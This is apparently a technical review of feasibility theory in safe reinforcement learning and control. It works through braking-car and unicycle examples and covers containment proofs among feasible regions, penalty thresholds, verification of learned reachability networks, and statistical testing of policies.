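With the second pair of parameters, the index requires d² ≥ 0.12 + 5v. The car at 8 m and 10 m/s satisfies this, since the required distance at that speed is about 7.1 m. One step of full braking takes it to 7 m and 9 m/s, which is also acceptable because the index requires 6.7 m. A second step takes it to 6.1 m and 8 m/s, but the index requires 6.3 m there. The problem at 7 m and 9 m/s therefore has no solution, although the car needs only 4.5 m to stop. In this case, full braking is initially feasible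 but not endlessly feasible, even though it is safe.

#### Policies during training

For RL, Yang and colleagues kept the constraint fixed and plotted the policy's regions at several points between iterations 10 and 10,000. At iteration 10, with a ten-step pointwise constraint, the regions were small, and the car crashed from high-speed states. The regions expanded during training, and by iteration 10,000 they were close to those of the MPC controller.

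With the safety index and the reachability constraint, the early policy was initially feasible in far more states than it was endlessly feasible in. Both constraints only check whether the next state is in the set, so a fast car some distance from the edge can pass under almost any policy, as it does under the half-braking policy at 8 m. An engineer who checked only the constraint at iteration 10 would therefore have greatly overestimated the region where the policy was safe. The barrier constraint gave a smaller difference because it rejects actions that use up the margin too quickly.

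These experiments illustrate the definitions well and support the claim that a policy's feasible regions can differ from those of the problem it is learning to solve. They are weaker evidence that RL can learn safe policies in general. The system has two state variables, the dynamics are known, and Yang and colleagues wrote the feasibility functions by hand, so the network didn't have to learn where the safe set was.

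#### An error of half a metre

The formula v²/20 in the reachability constraint ignores the car's 0.1 s steps, so it gives a limit of 5.0 m at 10 m/s instead of 5.5 m. For whole-number speeds, the limit is too short by 0.05v, which is 0.25 m at 5 m/s and 1 m at 20 m/s.

This matters for states between the two limits. At 5.2 m and 10 m/s, the formula leaves a margin of 0.20 m. Each step of full braking reduces the margin by 0.05 m, so it reaches zero after four steps. The car is then 1.8 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s, and no action satisfies the constraint at the next step. It later hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. The starting state was therefore initially feasible, but no policy was endlessly feasible in it. This contradicts the claim that the reachability constraint makes the two regions equal, at least for the formula and dynamics in the experiment.

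The other constraints handle this state better. The barrier function with k = 0.05 has the same formula, but its second condition requires a margin of at least 0.18 m at the next step, and full braking leaves only 0.15 m. The problem therefore has no solution, which is correct here. However, a valid barrier function must permit an action in every state, so this one is not valid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the limit on the margin empirically and did not verify this property.

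The better safety index puts the boundary at 5.86 m for a car at 10 m/s, on the safe side of 5.5 m. The boundary is safe because of the constant 0.12, which Yang and colleagues included to prevent small violations caused by numerical errors in the optimisation. Without it, the boundary would be 5.29 m, which is too short.

The definitions and theorems don't depend on this formula, so the error doesn't affect them. With the exact stopping distance for the stepped model, the reachability constraint has the property that Yang and colleagues claim. But an engineer who used the published formula on this car would accept starting states from which a crash is certain.

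### The unicycle experiment

A second experiment uses a task with no obvious safest action. A unicycle has to move forward past a round obstacle and stay at least 0.5 m from its centre. Its state is its two position coordinates, speed and heading. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² and turn at up to π/4 radians (45°) per second.

Yang and colleagues again use pointwise, barrier and reachability constraints. They derived the reachability function by hand for the car, but they can't do that here. Instead, they train a neural network to approximate it, together with the policy, using the discounted reachability equation. The design constraint therefore changes during training and contains the network's errors, so a policy that satisfies it may still be unsafe.

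The hand-written barrier function requires a distance of at least 0.7 m plus k times the speed at which the unicycle approaches the obstacle. If the unicycle heads straight for the obstacle at 1 m/s and can only brake, it covers 0.55 m before it stops. It must therefore start braking at least 1.05 m from the obstacle's centre, which requires k to be at least 0.35. Steering may make a smaller k safe, but the designer can't tell how much smaller from the stopping distance alone.

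### Whether the theory only renames invariance

A control theorist could object that most of this is already known. X\*, which Yang and colleagues call the maximum endlessly feasible region, is the viability kernel. A policy's endlessly feasible region is a forward-invariant set of states in which the policy satisfies g. If all initially feasible states are also endlessly feasible, the problem is what Gondhalekar and colleagues (2009) call strongly feasible.

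Yang and colleagues accept much of this. They note that X\* is closely related to the largest control-invariant set, and that an MPC controller's endlessly feasible region equals its largest persistently feasible set. However, they define persistent feasibility inconsistently. In most places they define it for the actions the MPC controller actually applies, but they also say that it typically requires only that some suitable action exists. The difference matters for the two-step problem at 8 m, which remains solvable under full braking but not under an MPC controller that penalises braking.

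According to the abstract of *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024), existing MPC theories "only consider the feasibility of optimal policy." That claim was too strong, since strong feasibility covers every feasible solution and Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings had published their work on suboptimal MPC in 1999. The revised abstract narrows the claim, acknowledging that MPC theory also covers suboptimal solutions.

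The narrower claim, that MPC theory gives no guarantee for a partly trained network, is easier to defend. A suboptimal MPC controller still applies a solution to its problem, but a network at iteration 10 may violate the design constraint in many states where a solution exists. Invariance theory does cover such a network, because an engineer can look for a forward-invariant set under any policy, so analysing an arbitrary policy isn't new either.

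The tutorial adds a systematic way to relate such a policy to the constraint that the designer used to train it. This helps an engineer work out why a car crashed. If the policy violated the design constraint while another policy could still have satisfied it and stopped the car, the engineer should train the policy further. If the policy satisfied the constraint until a crash was unavoidable, the constraint is too weak and the engineer should change it. Half braking from 8 m is the first case under the full-braking constraint and the second under the two-step constraint, although the car moves identically in both.

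The same definitions also apply to barrier functions, safety indices, cost functions and reachability functions, which researchers often analyse separately. Sharing definitions makes the methods easier to compare, though none of the methods originated in the tutorial.

However, it is hard to check directly whether a state is endlessly feasible, because this involves every permitted policy at every future step. The theory also uses the same dynamics f in both time domains, so it separates the design constraint from the real one but not the designer's model from the real car. If the model assumes a dry road and the real road is wet, full braking from 8 m and 10 m/s can be endlessly feasible in the model while the real car follows the half-braking trajectory in the table and crashes.

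## Which feasible regions contain which

To know where a trained network can safely drive the car, an engineer needs X(π), the network's own feasible region. Often the engineer has only the problem's feasible region, from an MPC solver, or the state's, from reachability analysis. Views of feasibility differ first on whether either of these can be used in place of X(π).

In general, neither the problem's initially feasible region nor its endlessly feasible region is a safe substitute for the network's own feasible region. The initially feasible region may include states from which every policy crashes. The endlessly feasible region is a safe substitute if the network satisfies the design constraint everywhere in it. X\* is a safe substitute only if the network never takes the car out of X\*. These conditions follow from short proofs about which regions contain which.

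For a design constraint g, let *Init* be the problem's initially feasible region and *Endless* its endlessly feasible region. Init(π) and Endless(π) are the corresponding regions of a policy π. All four depend on g, but X(π) and X\* do not.

### Containments that always hold

The symbol ⊆ means "lies within or equals". For every policy and every design constraint:

- Endless ⊆ Init ⊆ the states with h(x) ≤ 0
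- Endless(π) ⊆ Init(π) ⊆ Init
- Endless(π) ⊆ X(π) ⊆ X\*
- Endless ⊆ X\*

The first two lines follow almost directly from the definitions. An endlessly feasible state is also initially feasible, and an initially feasible state satisfies h because g must be at least as strict as h at the current step. If π satisfies g now and at every later state, then π satisfies g now, so at least one policy satisfies g now.

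For the third line, suppose π satisfies g in the starting state and in every state it leads to. Each of these states then also satisfies h, so π is safe forever and the starting state is in X(π). The starting state is also in X\*, because at least one policy, π, keeps the system safe from there.

The fourth line needs an extra step because it doesn't start from a given policy. From a state in Endless, the first action of any policy that satisfies g leads to a state that is also in Endless, because any sequence of permitted choices from there was already possible from the first state. A policy that chooses such an action in every state of Endless therefore never leaves it, and so never violates h.

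The table shows where each region begins for a car at 10 m/s, with half braking (5 m/s²) as the policy. A region that begins at a shorter distance is larger. For comparison, X\* begins at 5.5 m and X(π) at 10.5 m. The two-second rule requires d to be at least 2v, now and at the next step.

| Design constraint | Init | Endless | Init(π) | Endless(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 for two steps | 1.9 m | none | 1.95 m | 10.5 m |
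| Full-braking distance, now and next step | 5.5 m | 5.5 m | 6 m | 10.5 m |
| Two-second rule | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |

### Pairs with no fixed order

Init can be larger or smaller than X\*. At 10 m/s it is larger under the two-step constraint and smaller under the two-second rule. Sometimes neither region contains the other. For example, the badly tuned safety index from the braking experiments, which requires d² ≥ 0.12 + 5v, rejects a car at 6 m and 10 m/s, although the car could stop in time. It accepts a car at 15 m and 20 m/s, which needs 21 m to stop. We therefore can't tell whether a state is safe from whether the problem has a solution there.

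Likewise, neither Init(π) nor X(π) always contains the other. Half braking satisfies the two-step constraint at distances of 1.95 m or more but is safe only at 10.5 m or more. It satisfies the two-second rule only at 20 m or more.

The comparison between Endless and X(π) matters more for the dispute, because Endless is the region an MPC designer would want to certify. Under the two-second rule, Endless begins at 20 m, well inside X(π). Under the full-braking constraint, it begins at 5.5 m, so it includes states from which half braking crashes. Proving that a problem is endlessly feasible from a state therefore doesn't prove that a particular network is safe there.

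Endless(π) is always a safe substitute for X(π), but it may be much smaller. In the unicycle experiment, Yang and colleagues observed runs that avoided the obstacle despite starting outside the barrier constraint's region. The share of X(π) that Endless(π) covers depends on g. If g requires the policy's feasibility function to be at most zero in the current state, the two regions are equal. X(π) is therefore the largest endlessly feasible region the policy can have under any design constraint.

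### When the problem's region can stand in for the policy's

The theorem in the tutorial includes one containment that holds only under a condition. If Init(π) = Init, meaning that π satisfies the design constraint wherever any policy can, then Endless ⊆ Endless(π). The proof follows the car one step at a time:

1. Take a state in Endless. It is in Init, so by the condition π satisfies g there.
2. Since π is now one of the permitted policies, the definition of endless feasibility puts the next state in Init.
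3. By the condition, π also satisfies g in that state, and the argument repeats at every later step.

The theorem's assumption is stronger than the proof needs. The car never leaves Endless, so π has to satisfy g only there, not in the rest of Init. This weaker condition is also necessary, because if Endless lies within Endless(π), it also lies within Init(π). An engineer who wants to use Endless for a network therefore has to check the network's actions throughout Endless, but nowhere else.

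An exact solution passes this check because a policy that solves the problem from every state in Init satisfies the problem's constraint in all of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy's endless region lies between Endless and Init. A network that has not fully converged may fail the check.

An MPC controller applies only the first action of each plan, so it may not follow any plan to the end and isn't necessarily a solution when viewed as a single policy. With the five-step constraint, for example, every plan from 4 m at 10 m/s starts with four steps of full braking. After one step the problem has no solution, so whether the car keeps to its original plan depends on what the controller does when the solver fails. This difficulty doesn't arise from a state in Endless, because every applied action is the first action of a permitted policy and the definition of Endless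 covers a new choice of policy at each step.

#### A missing condition

The tutorial's introduction to endless feasibility describes the problem's endless region as a subset of "any policy's EFR" (endlessly feasible region). This omits the condition included in the theorem it refers to, and without that condition the claim is false. Under the full-braking constraint, Endless equals X\*, so it includes a car at 8 m and 10 m/s. A policy that never brakes drives that car into the obstacle, and the policy's own endless region contains only parked cars.

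For an arbitrary policy, known regions bound the feasible region only from above, although the introduction says they bound it from below as well. Endless(π) lies within both Init(π) and X\*, but both it and X(π) may be empty. The braking car example doesn't show this because a parked car stays parked under every policy. If the car could also accelerate, a policy that always accelerated would crash from every distance, and its feasible region would be empty, although X\* would still contain many states.

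### Weaker and stricter constraints

If the problem too often has no solution, relaxing the constraint enlarges Init. But if the constraint is already weaker than the real one, relaxing it further can only shrink Endless or leave it unchanged.

Say that constraint A is weaker than constraint B if every policy that satisfies B from a state also satisfies A from that state. Suppose that B is in turn weaker than the real constraint, so that every policy that is safe forever satisfies B. Then

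Endless under A ⊆ Endless under B ⊆ X\* ⊆ Init under B ⊆ Init under A.

The right-hand half is easier. From any state in X\*, some policy is safe forever. That policy satisfies B, so the state is in Init under B. Any policy that satisfies B also satisfies A, so the state is also in Init under A.

To prove the left-hand half, we start with a state in Endless under A. Every endlessly feasible state lies in X\*, so this state is in Init under B. If the controller follows any policy that satisfies B, that policy also satisfies A, so the next state is again in Endless under A and therefore in Init under B. The same argument applies at every later step, so the starting state is in Endless under B.

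A weaker constraint thus allows more starting states and more actions, and some of the extra actions lead to states with no solution. The braking car shows both effects when the design constraint is d ≥ 0 for n steps. As n grows from two to ten, Init shrinks, and its boundary at 10 m/s moves from 1.9 m to 5.5 m. Endless grows, and it includes every state in X\* with a speed of up to n − 1 m/s. At these speeds, full braking can stop the car within the n − 1 steps after the first action, and the plan must keep the car clear of the obstacle for all of those steps.

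#### Why the order fails for stricter constraints

If both constraints are stricter than the real one, the stricter of the two still has the smaller Init, but its Endless may be smaller or larger. Suppose a car travelling at 5 m/s is 8 m from the obstacle, and compare two constraints:

- The first requires the car to be at least 2 m from the obstacle now, and to come to rest within ten steps without hitting it.
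- The second adds that the car must have enough room to stop 2 m short of the obstacle, both now and at the next step.

Any policy that satisfies either constraint is safe forever, because the car ends up parked. But the first constraint lets the controller replan and keep coasting. After twelve steps the car is 2 m away and moving at 5 m/s. The controller may coast once more, because the car would then be 1.5 m away and would have just enough room to stop. But 1.5 m is less than the required 2 m, so the next problem has no solution. The starting state is therefore not endlessly feasible under the first constraint.

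Under the second constraint, the controller must start braking early enough to stop 2 m short. Every permitted action keeps such a stop possible, so the same starting state is endlessly feasible. The stricter constraint has the larger endless region here because it rules out coasting until too little distance is left to stop.

Making a constraint stricter can also shrink Endless. At 5 m/s the car needs 1.5 m to stop, so Endless under the second constraint begins at 3.5 m. If the designer increases the margin in both requirements from 2 m to 4 m, Endless begins at 5.5 m. Yang and colleagues warn in a remark that the order may fail for stricter constraints, because a policy that only the looser constraint permits may lead to a state with no solution.

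### When all the regions coincide

An engineer would ideally use a design constraint for which one easily computed region gives all the others. Init, Endless, Init(π), Endless(π), X(π) and X\* are all equal if three conditions hold:

1. Init = X\*.
2. Endless = Init.
3. The policy satisfies the design constraint everywhere in Init.

By the first two conditions, X\* equals Endless. By the third, Endless lies within Endless(π), which lies within X(π), which lies within X\*. This chain begins and ends with the same set, so all the sets in it are equal. Init(π) lies between Endless(π) and Init, so it is the same set too. The conditions are also necessary, since each one only requires some of the six regions to be equal.

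Each condition can fail when the other two hold. The two-second rule meets the second condition, and half braking meets the third under that rule at speeds up to 10 m/s, but the first fails because Init is too small. The full-braking constraint meets the first two, but half braking fails the third. A constraint that requires the present state to be in X\* but doesn't restrict the next one meets the first and third, because Init is then X\* and every policy satisfies the constraint throughout it. It fails the second because, at 6 m and 10 m/s, the controller may coast to 5 m, where a crash is certain.

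That last constraint also meets both conditions that Yang and colleagues list as necessary for Endless = Init. Init lies within X\*, and every state in Init has an action that leads back into Init. But endless feasibility requires *every* permitted action to lead back.

#### Repairing the proof for a finite horizon

In the tutorial, Yang and colleagues define X\* as the union of the endless regions of all design constraints. A theorem equates this union with the set of states from which some policy is safe forever. To prove that the union contains all of these states, they choose the real constraint over infinitely many steps as the design constraint. But their definition of a design constraint allows only finitely many steps, so the proof relies on a constraint that the definition excludes.

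A two-step constraint fills the gap by requiring the present state to satisfy h and the next state to be in S, the set of states from which some policy is safe forever.

- Every state in S has a solution. The policy that is safe from there satisfies h now, and it is still safe from the next state, so the next state is in S.
- Every state with a solution is in S. The car can take the permitted action and then follow a policy that is safe from the next state.
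- Every permitted action leads to a state in S, where the problem again has a solution.

Init and Endless therefore both equal S, and S is part of the union. The union contains nothing else, because every endlessly feasible state has a policy that is safe forever, so the theorem is correct as stated.

The tutorial later lists almost the same constraint as one that makes Init and Endless equal, but writes it in terms of X\*. Using that version here would be circular, because this proof shows that X\* equals S. The repair also doesn't help compute X\*, since a designer must already know S to write the constraint.

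The result on weaker constraints, as stated above, does not need this repair because it uses the infinite real constraint only for comparison. The controller never has to solve a problem with that constraint.

### Combining two policies

X\* contains every state that some policy can keep safe, possibly a different policy for each state. In a deterministic system, a single policy can keep all of these states safe.

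Two policies, A and B, can be combined into one that uses A whenever the state is in X(A) and B otherwise. If the car starts in X(A), it stays there, because X(A) is forward-invariant under A. If it starts in X(B) but outside X(A), it follows B and stays in X(B) unless it enters X(A), after which it follows A and never switches back. In both cases it meets only acceptable states, so the feasible region of the combined policy contains both X(A) and X(B).

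The region can be larger than this union, depending on which policy has priority. Suppose A brakes fully above 5 m/s and at only 2 m/s² otherwise, while B does the reverse.

| Policy | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Distance needed at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 m | 6.5 m |
| B | 20.5 m | 1.5 m |
| A where A is safe, otherwise B | 10.5 m | 1.5 m |
| B where B is safe, otherwise A | 5.5 m | 1.5 m |

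When A has priority, the combined policy needs the shorter of the two distances at each of these speeds. When B has priority, it needs no more distance than full braking. If the car starts at 10 m/s with 5.5 m left, neither policy is safe on its own, but A slows the car to 5 m/s with 1.5 m left, and from there B is safe.

The argument extends to all of X\*. Since X\* is control-invariant, some policy never leaves it, and any such policy is safe from every state in X\*. Yang and colleagues use this fact in their 2023 paper to show that a policy has the maximum feasible region if it keeps that region forward-invariant. The converse is also true, so X(π) equals X\* exactly when the policy, started in X\*, never leaves it. The perfect filter of Oh and colleagues enforces this condition for any network, but the resulting feasible region is that of the network and filter together.

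Switching also works with random dynamics if each region contains only states from which its policy is safe with probability 1. It can fail if the regions allow some risk. Suppose B has a 1% chance of crashing in the first step and would be safe afterwards, but the car then enters a state where A has priority and has a 1% chance of crashing. Each policy meets a 1% risk limit in the state where it takes over, but the total risk is almost 2%.

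### Penalties large enough to make the optimum safe

Many RL practitioners subtract a penalty from the reward when the system fails, instead of using a design constraint, and hope that the best policy will avoid failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for deterministic systems with bounded rewards, there is a finite threshold p\* such that, for every larger penalty, all optimal policies are safe from every state in X\*. These policies also earn as much reward as the best policy for the constrained problem. Raising the penalty further doesn't make them more cautious, since they never incur it when they start in X\*.

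The theorem assumes that failure cannot be postponed indefinitely. There must be a time T such that every trajectory that starts outside X\* fails within T steps, whatever the policy does. Discounting then reduces the penalty to no less than γ^T times its full size, so a large enough penalty makes every state outside X\* worse than every state inside it. The threshold has to be high enough to make leaving X\* a bad choice even when the action that leaves earns a high immediate reward. In discrete time it is

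p\* = [ R_out (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

R_out is the highest one-step reward outside X\*. R_leave is the highest reward for an action whose next state is outside X\*, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action whose next state is inside X\*. V_min is the lowest total reward of the best safe policy over all starting states in X\*.

For the braking car at speeds up to 10 m/s, T is 10, because a car that cannot stop in time hits the obstacle within ten steps. The reward is −a², so R_out and R_leave are 0 (coasting) and R_stay is −100 (full braking). The worst starting state in X\* requires ten steps of full braking. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about −956 and the threshold is about 1,169. The threshold rises to about 2,187 with γ = 0.9 and to 409,400 with γ = 0.5, because the penalty for a crash ten steps away is then discounted almost to zero.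 The formula gives a sufficient penalty, and a smaller one may also work.

Massiani and colleagues used a simulated satellite, which must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, to illustrate how much the threshold depends on the reward. They computed the optimal values on a grid, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was for reaching the target state, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target distance, whatever its speed, some doomed states also earned rewards, and the penalty had to be 111. With a reward that discouraged high speed and thrust, the penalty had to be 136.

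The discounted penalty for failing after N steps is pγ^N, which is p times the constraint decay function. If the task reward is zero everywhere, the optimal value is therefore negative at exactly the states outside X\*, so training on the penalty alone amounts to computing X\*.

#### Limits of the result

The assumption on T often does not hold in smooth continuous-time models, because a system just outside X\* can take arbitrarily long to fail, so no single T exists. Massiani and colleagues argue that real systems may still fail within a bounded time, but an engineer would have to establish this separately.

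The result also does not extend to problems that allow some risk. In a small example with γ = 0.1, a risky action adds to both the reward and the risk, and under a risk limit of 0.01 the best policy takes it with probability 0.1. With a penalty in place of the limit, the optimal policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability is equally good. No penalty makes the best policy the only optimal one, so an optimal policy for the penalised problem may far exceed the risk limit or be needlessly cautious.

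The theorem covers only exact optimal policies. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so a large penalty outside X\* can also change the values it learns inside X\*. Massiani and colleagues do not establish whether any finite penalty guarantees that the best policy a network can represent is safe. Very large penalties can also worsen exploration and numerical optimisation, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although computing it exactly is often impossible.

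## Whether a learned feasible region can be trusted

The containments above hold for exact regions, which engineers rarely have. For a system with more than a few state variables, they usually train a neural network to output a feasibility value for each state, and treat every state whose value is below some threshold as safe. This *learned region* estimates the policy's true region, X(π), and can be too small or, more dangerously, too large.

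Researchers also disagree about whether such a network counts as evidence of safety. On its own it is weak evidence, because the usual training methods can produce a region that is too large even when training goes well. But engineers can check the learned region by proving it valid for a model of the system or by testing the policy from random starting states.

### How a learned region goes wrong

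Training reduces the average mismatch between the two sides of a recursion at sampled states, so the network may be wrong at states between the samples. Even a small mismatch can allow a large error, because mismatches accumulate along a trajectory. For a discounted recursion, the error can be as large as the mismatch divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 1 cm at every state allows an error of 1 m. For a car at 10 m/s, that error could move the learned limit from 5.5 m to 4.5 m.

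An ordinary network also can't reproduce some feasibility functions. Under full braking at 10 m/s, the constraint decay function is 0 at 5.5 m and 0.904 at 5.49 m, where the car hits the obstacle after ten steps. A continuous network can't reproduce this jump, so it must be wrong on at least one side of the limit.

#### Discounting

Even an exact solution of the discounted reachability recursion, F = (1 − γ)h + γ max{h, F′}, can mark a doomed state as safe, as it did for the car at 0.65 m. (F′ is the value at the next state.) To see when this happens, suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer sets h to −10 before a crash and +1 from the crash onwards. After the crash, F is 1. At each earlier step, F is −0.1 plus 0.99 times the next value, so k steps before the crash

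F = 11 × 0.99^k − 10.

| Steps before the crash | Without discounting | With γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | −1.00 |

The discounted function therefore marks every state ten or more steps before the crash as safe. The half-braking car at 8 m and 10 m/s gets a value of −0.15, even though it hits the obstacle at step 11.

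This error always enlarges the region, because the discounted right-hand side is at most max{h, F′}. A larger γ reduces the error but does not eliminate it. The mistake begins 96 steps before the crash with γ = 0.999, compared with one step before it with γ = 0.9.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted recursion for problems of reaching a set of states. It has a single solution, whose zero level matches that of the original reachability problem. This would remove the discounting error for such problems, but a network trained on the recursion would still have errors from sampling and approximation.

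#### Thresholds

The decay function's zero level is correct despite the discount, but its threshold causes a similar error. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 covers 229 steps, which is only about 23 seconds for the car. A threshold of 0.01 extends this to 458 steps.

Network errors limit how low the threshold can go. If the network's output can be off by 0.05, a threshold below 0.05 may reject safe states. With a threshold of 0.1, an accepted state's true value could be as high as 0.15, which rules out a violation for only 188 steps.

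The smooth violation measure of Hao and colleagues can cause the opposite error, because its small positive values in acceptable states add up. If the measure is 0.001 at every step and γ is 0.99, the discounted total is 0.09, just under a threshold of 0.1, although the policy never violates the constraint.

#### Bounding the error

If engineers can prove that the network's error is at most ε everywhere, they can still use it to classify states. States with an output of −ε or less are safe, those with an output above ε are unsafe, and those in between are undecided. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) takes this approach, using formal verification to bound the training loss over the whole domain instead of only at the sampled states.

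### Proving that a region is valid

Engineers can also avoid the question of accuracy altogether. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify two properties of a network V under a fixed policy π. (Hamilton-Jacobi is the name of the reachability equation in continuous time.)

- Wherever V is at most zero, the state satisfies the constraint.
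- Wherever V is at most zero, V is also at most zero at the next state under π.

A region with both properties is a forward-invariant set of acceptable states, so it lies within X(π). V can be a very poor estimate of the worst future constraint value and still pass. It can also pass by marking no state as safe, so engineers need to know how much of X(π) a verified region covers.

#### Checking a box of states at once

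A program can check infinitely many states at once by bounding a function over a box that contains them. An example is the one-second rule for the car, V = v − d, with full braking as the policy. At speeds of at least 1 m/s, one step changes the distance to d − 0.1v and the speed to v − 1, so the next value of V is 1.1v − 1 − d.

For speeds of 4–5 m/s and distances of 6–7 m, the next value is at most 1.1 × 5 − 1 − 6 = −1.5, so one calculation proves the second property for every state in the box.

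For the same speeds and distances of 4–5 m, the bound is 0.5, so the proof fails, even though no state in the region violates the property. The bound is too loose because it combines the highest speed, 5 m/s, with the shortest distance, 4 m, and a car in that state is not in the region. The program therefore splits the box into quarters. The bounds are at most zero in three of them, and the fourth touches the region only at a corner it shares with the others, which completes the proof.

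The checked boxes must also contain every state the car can reach from the region in one step. Otherwise the car could move to a state where the proof doesn't apply.

#### Bounding a network

The braking example is easy because V is linear. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, because each unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input has the same sign throughout the box, the unit is linear there. Otherwise, the program has to handle both cases or use an approximate bound.

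Yang and colleagues consider both cases by giving each such unit a variable that is either 0 or 1. They then use a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver to search for a state in the region whose next state is outside it. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the region is forward-invariant. This method is exact apart from numerical tolerances, but the number of cases can double with every unit. The program also has to include two copies of the value network, one for each state, along with the policy and the dynamics.

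*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses approximate bounds instead. The method encloses the network and its slope between linear functions over a small region and does the same for the dynamics. If these bounds prove neither the barrier condition nor a violation, the method splits the region along its longest edge and repeats the check.

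### What researchers have verified

Yang and colleagues first train the network with the discounted recursion, using γ = 0.9, which tends to make the region too large. They then search for counterexamples with a gradient-based method and retrain the network on them. When the search stops finding any, they run the MILP solver. If the solver finds another counterexample, they go back to training.

Retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink the region, sometimes until nothing is left. One way to counteract this is to search outside the region for acceptable states from which the policy enters it in one step, and train the network to include them.

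The method produced a verified region on all nine simulated tasks. The last column gives the share of the policy's feasible states that lie in the verified region.

| Task | State variables | Solver runs until success | Time for final run (s) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 94.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 3.9 | 96.2% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1 | 11.6 | 91.1% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 4 | 1.4 | 75.0% |
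| Quadrotor | 4 | 1 | 2.9 | 90.6% |
| Cart pole | 4 | 1 | 171.5 | 40.4% |
| Point mass | 4 | 4 | 48.2 | 59.4% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 2 | 311.9 | 87.2% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 15 | 5.5 | 40.3% |

Including retraining, but not the initial training, this took between 29 seconds and about 14 minutes per task.

On each task, every solver run before the last found a violation that the gradient search had missed. This happened 21 times across the nine tasks, 14 of them on the robot arm. Failing to find a counterexample, even with a search designed to find one, is therefore poor evidence that none exist.

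Yang and colleagues also looked at an unverified network for the robot dog, trained by a method that He and colleagues had used for a safety filter on a real robot. On one trajectory that ended in a violation, the network's value was negative at the start, which wrongly classified the starting state as safe. Yang and colleagues chose this trajectory as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

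#### Larger regions from better counterexamples

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) keeps the solver but changes the search. It uses an ensemble of decision trees to map whole areas where violations are likely, then draws training states from them. The table gives averages over three runs for this method and for the paper's tuned version of the earlier one.

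| Task | State variables | Share covered, earlier method | Share covered, new method | Total time, earlier → new (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 → 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 → 1,287 |
| Cart pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 → 1,970 |
| Model racing car | 4 | none in 150 minutes | 61.6% | timeout → 1,729 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 → 1,732 |

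The new method did substantially better on the robot arm. The speed comparison is harder to judge, because Yang and colleagues reported about 860 seconds for their own robot arm run, although on different hardware and with a smaller region. The new method did slightly worse on the cart pole, which Clement and colleagues attribute to a curved boundary that their rectangular areas approximate badly.

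They also tried drawing counterexamples uniformly at random. This worked on the pendulum but took more iterations. It produced no verified region on the robot arm within 5,000 iterations, whereas the new method produced one in about 2,130.

#### Barrier functions

Vertovec and colleagues verified neural barrier functions on all six of their benchmarks, taking between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes. The slowest case required about three million small regions. The largest network had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, while Yang and colleagues used two layers of 32. An older type of solver, dReal, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two benchmarks that the new method verified in under six seconds each, and it timed out on two others.

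They report certifying 100% of the state space in every case, which means that they completed the check everywhere. The safe set that passed could still be much smaller than X\*, so the 100% is not comparable with the shares in the tables above.

A valid barrier function shows that the set it defines lies within X\*, but not that a particular trained policy stays in that set.

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) extends verification to filters that use learned values of state-action pairs, because approximation errors may put unsafe states in the learned safe set.

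#### What these proofs leave open

Most of these results are not proofs about RL policies. Yang and colleagues used hand-designed linear policies with control limits on eight of their nine tasks, and a trained neural policy only for the robot dog. Clement and colleagues verified regions for fixed backup controllers. A filter built on such a region can protect an RL policy, but X(π) for the unfiltered policy remains unknown.

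For tasks with nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues also replaced the dynamics with a neural network so that the solver could handle them. The proof therefore applies to the learned model. Clement and colleagues make the same assumption explicit in their filter theorem, which requires the learned model of the backup controller to be exact throughout the safe region. They suggest adding a margin for model error but do not include one in the proof.

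### Testing from random starts

Engineers test a policy by drawing starting states at random from a chosen distribution, running the policy from each one, and counting the failures. This requires no mathematical model of the dynamics and works for a network of any size.

If the policy fails from 0.1% of starts, the chance of 3,000 independent starts without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Engineers who see 3,000 such runs without a failure can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. If one run fails, they need about 4,700 runs to reach the same conclusion.

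For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n, so small tests give only a loose bound. Clement and colleagues tested their racing-car filter in five simulated runs with random obstacles and disturbances, and it had no collisions, while the backup controller alone collided in four of five. The filter helped, but zero collisions in five runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to 45%. The filtered MPC networks described earlier had no violations in 3,000 episodes per policy, which gives a bound of about 0.1% if the episodes were independent.

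#### What the bound does not cover

The bound applies only to the distribution of starts the engineers used. Suppose the car starts at 10 m/s from a distance between 5.5 m and 105.5 m, all equally likely, and it crashes every time it starts in the nearest centimetre and never otherwise. The failure probability is then 0.01%, so the bound of 0.1% is correct, but 3,000 random starts miss that centimetre entirely 74% of the time.

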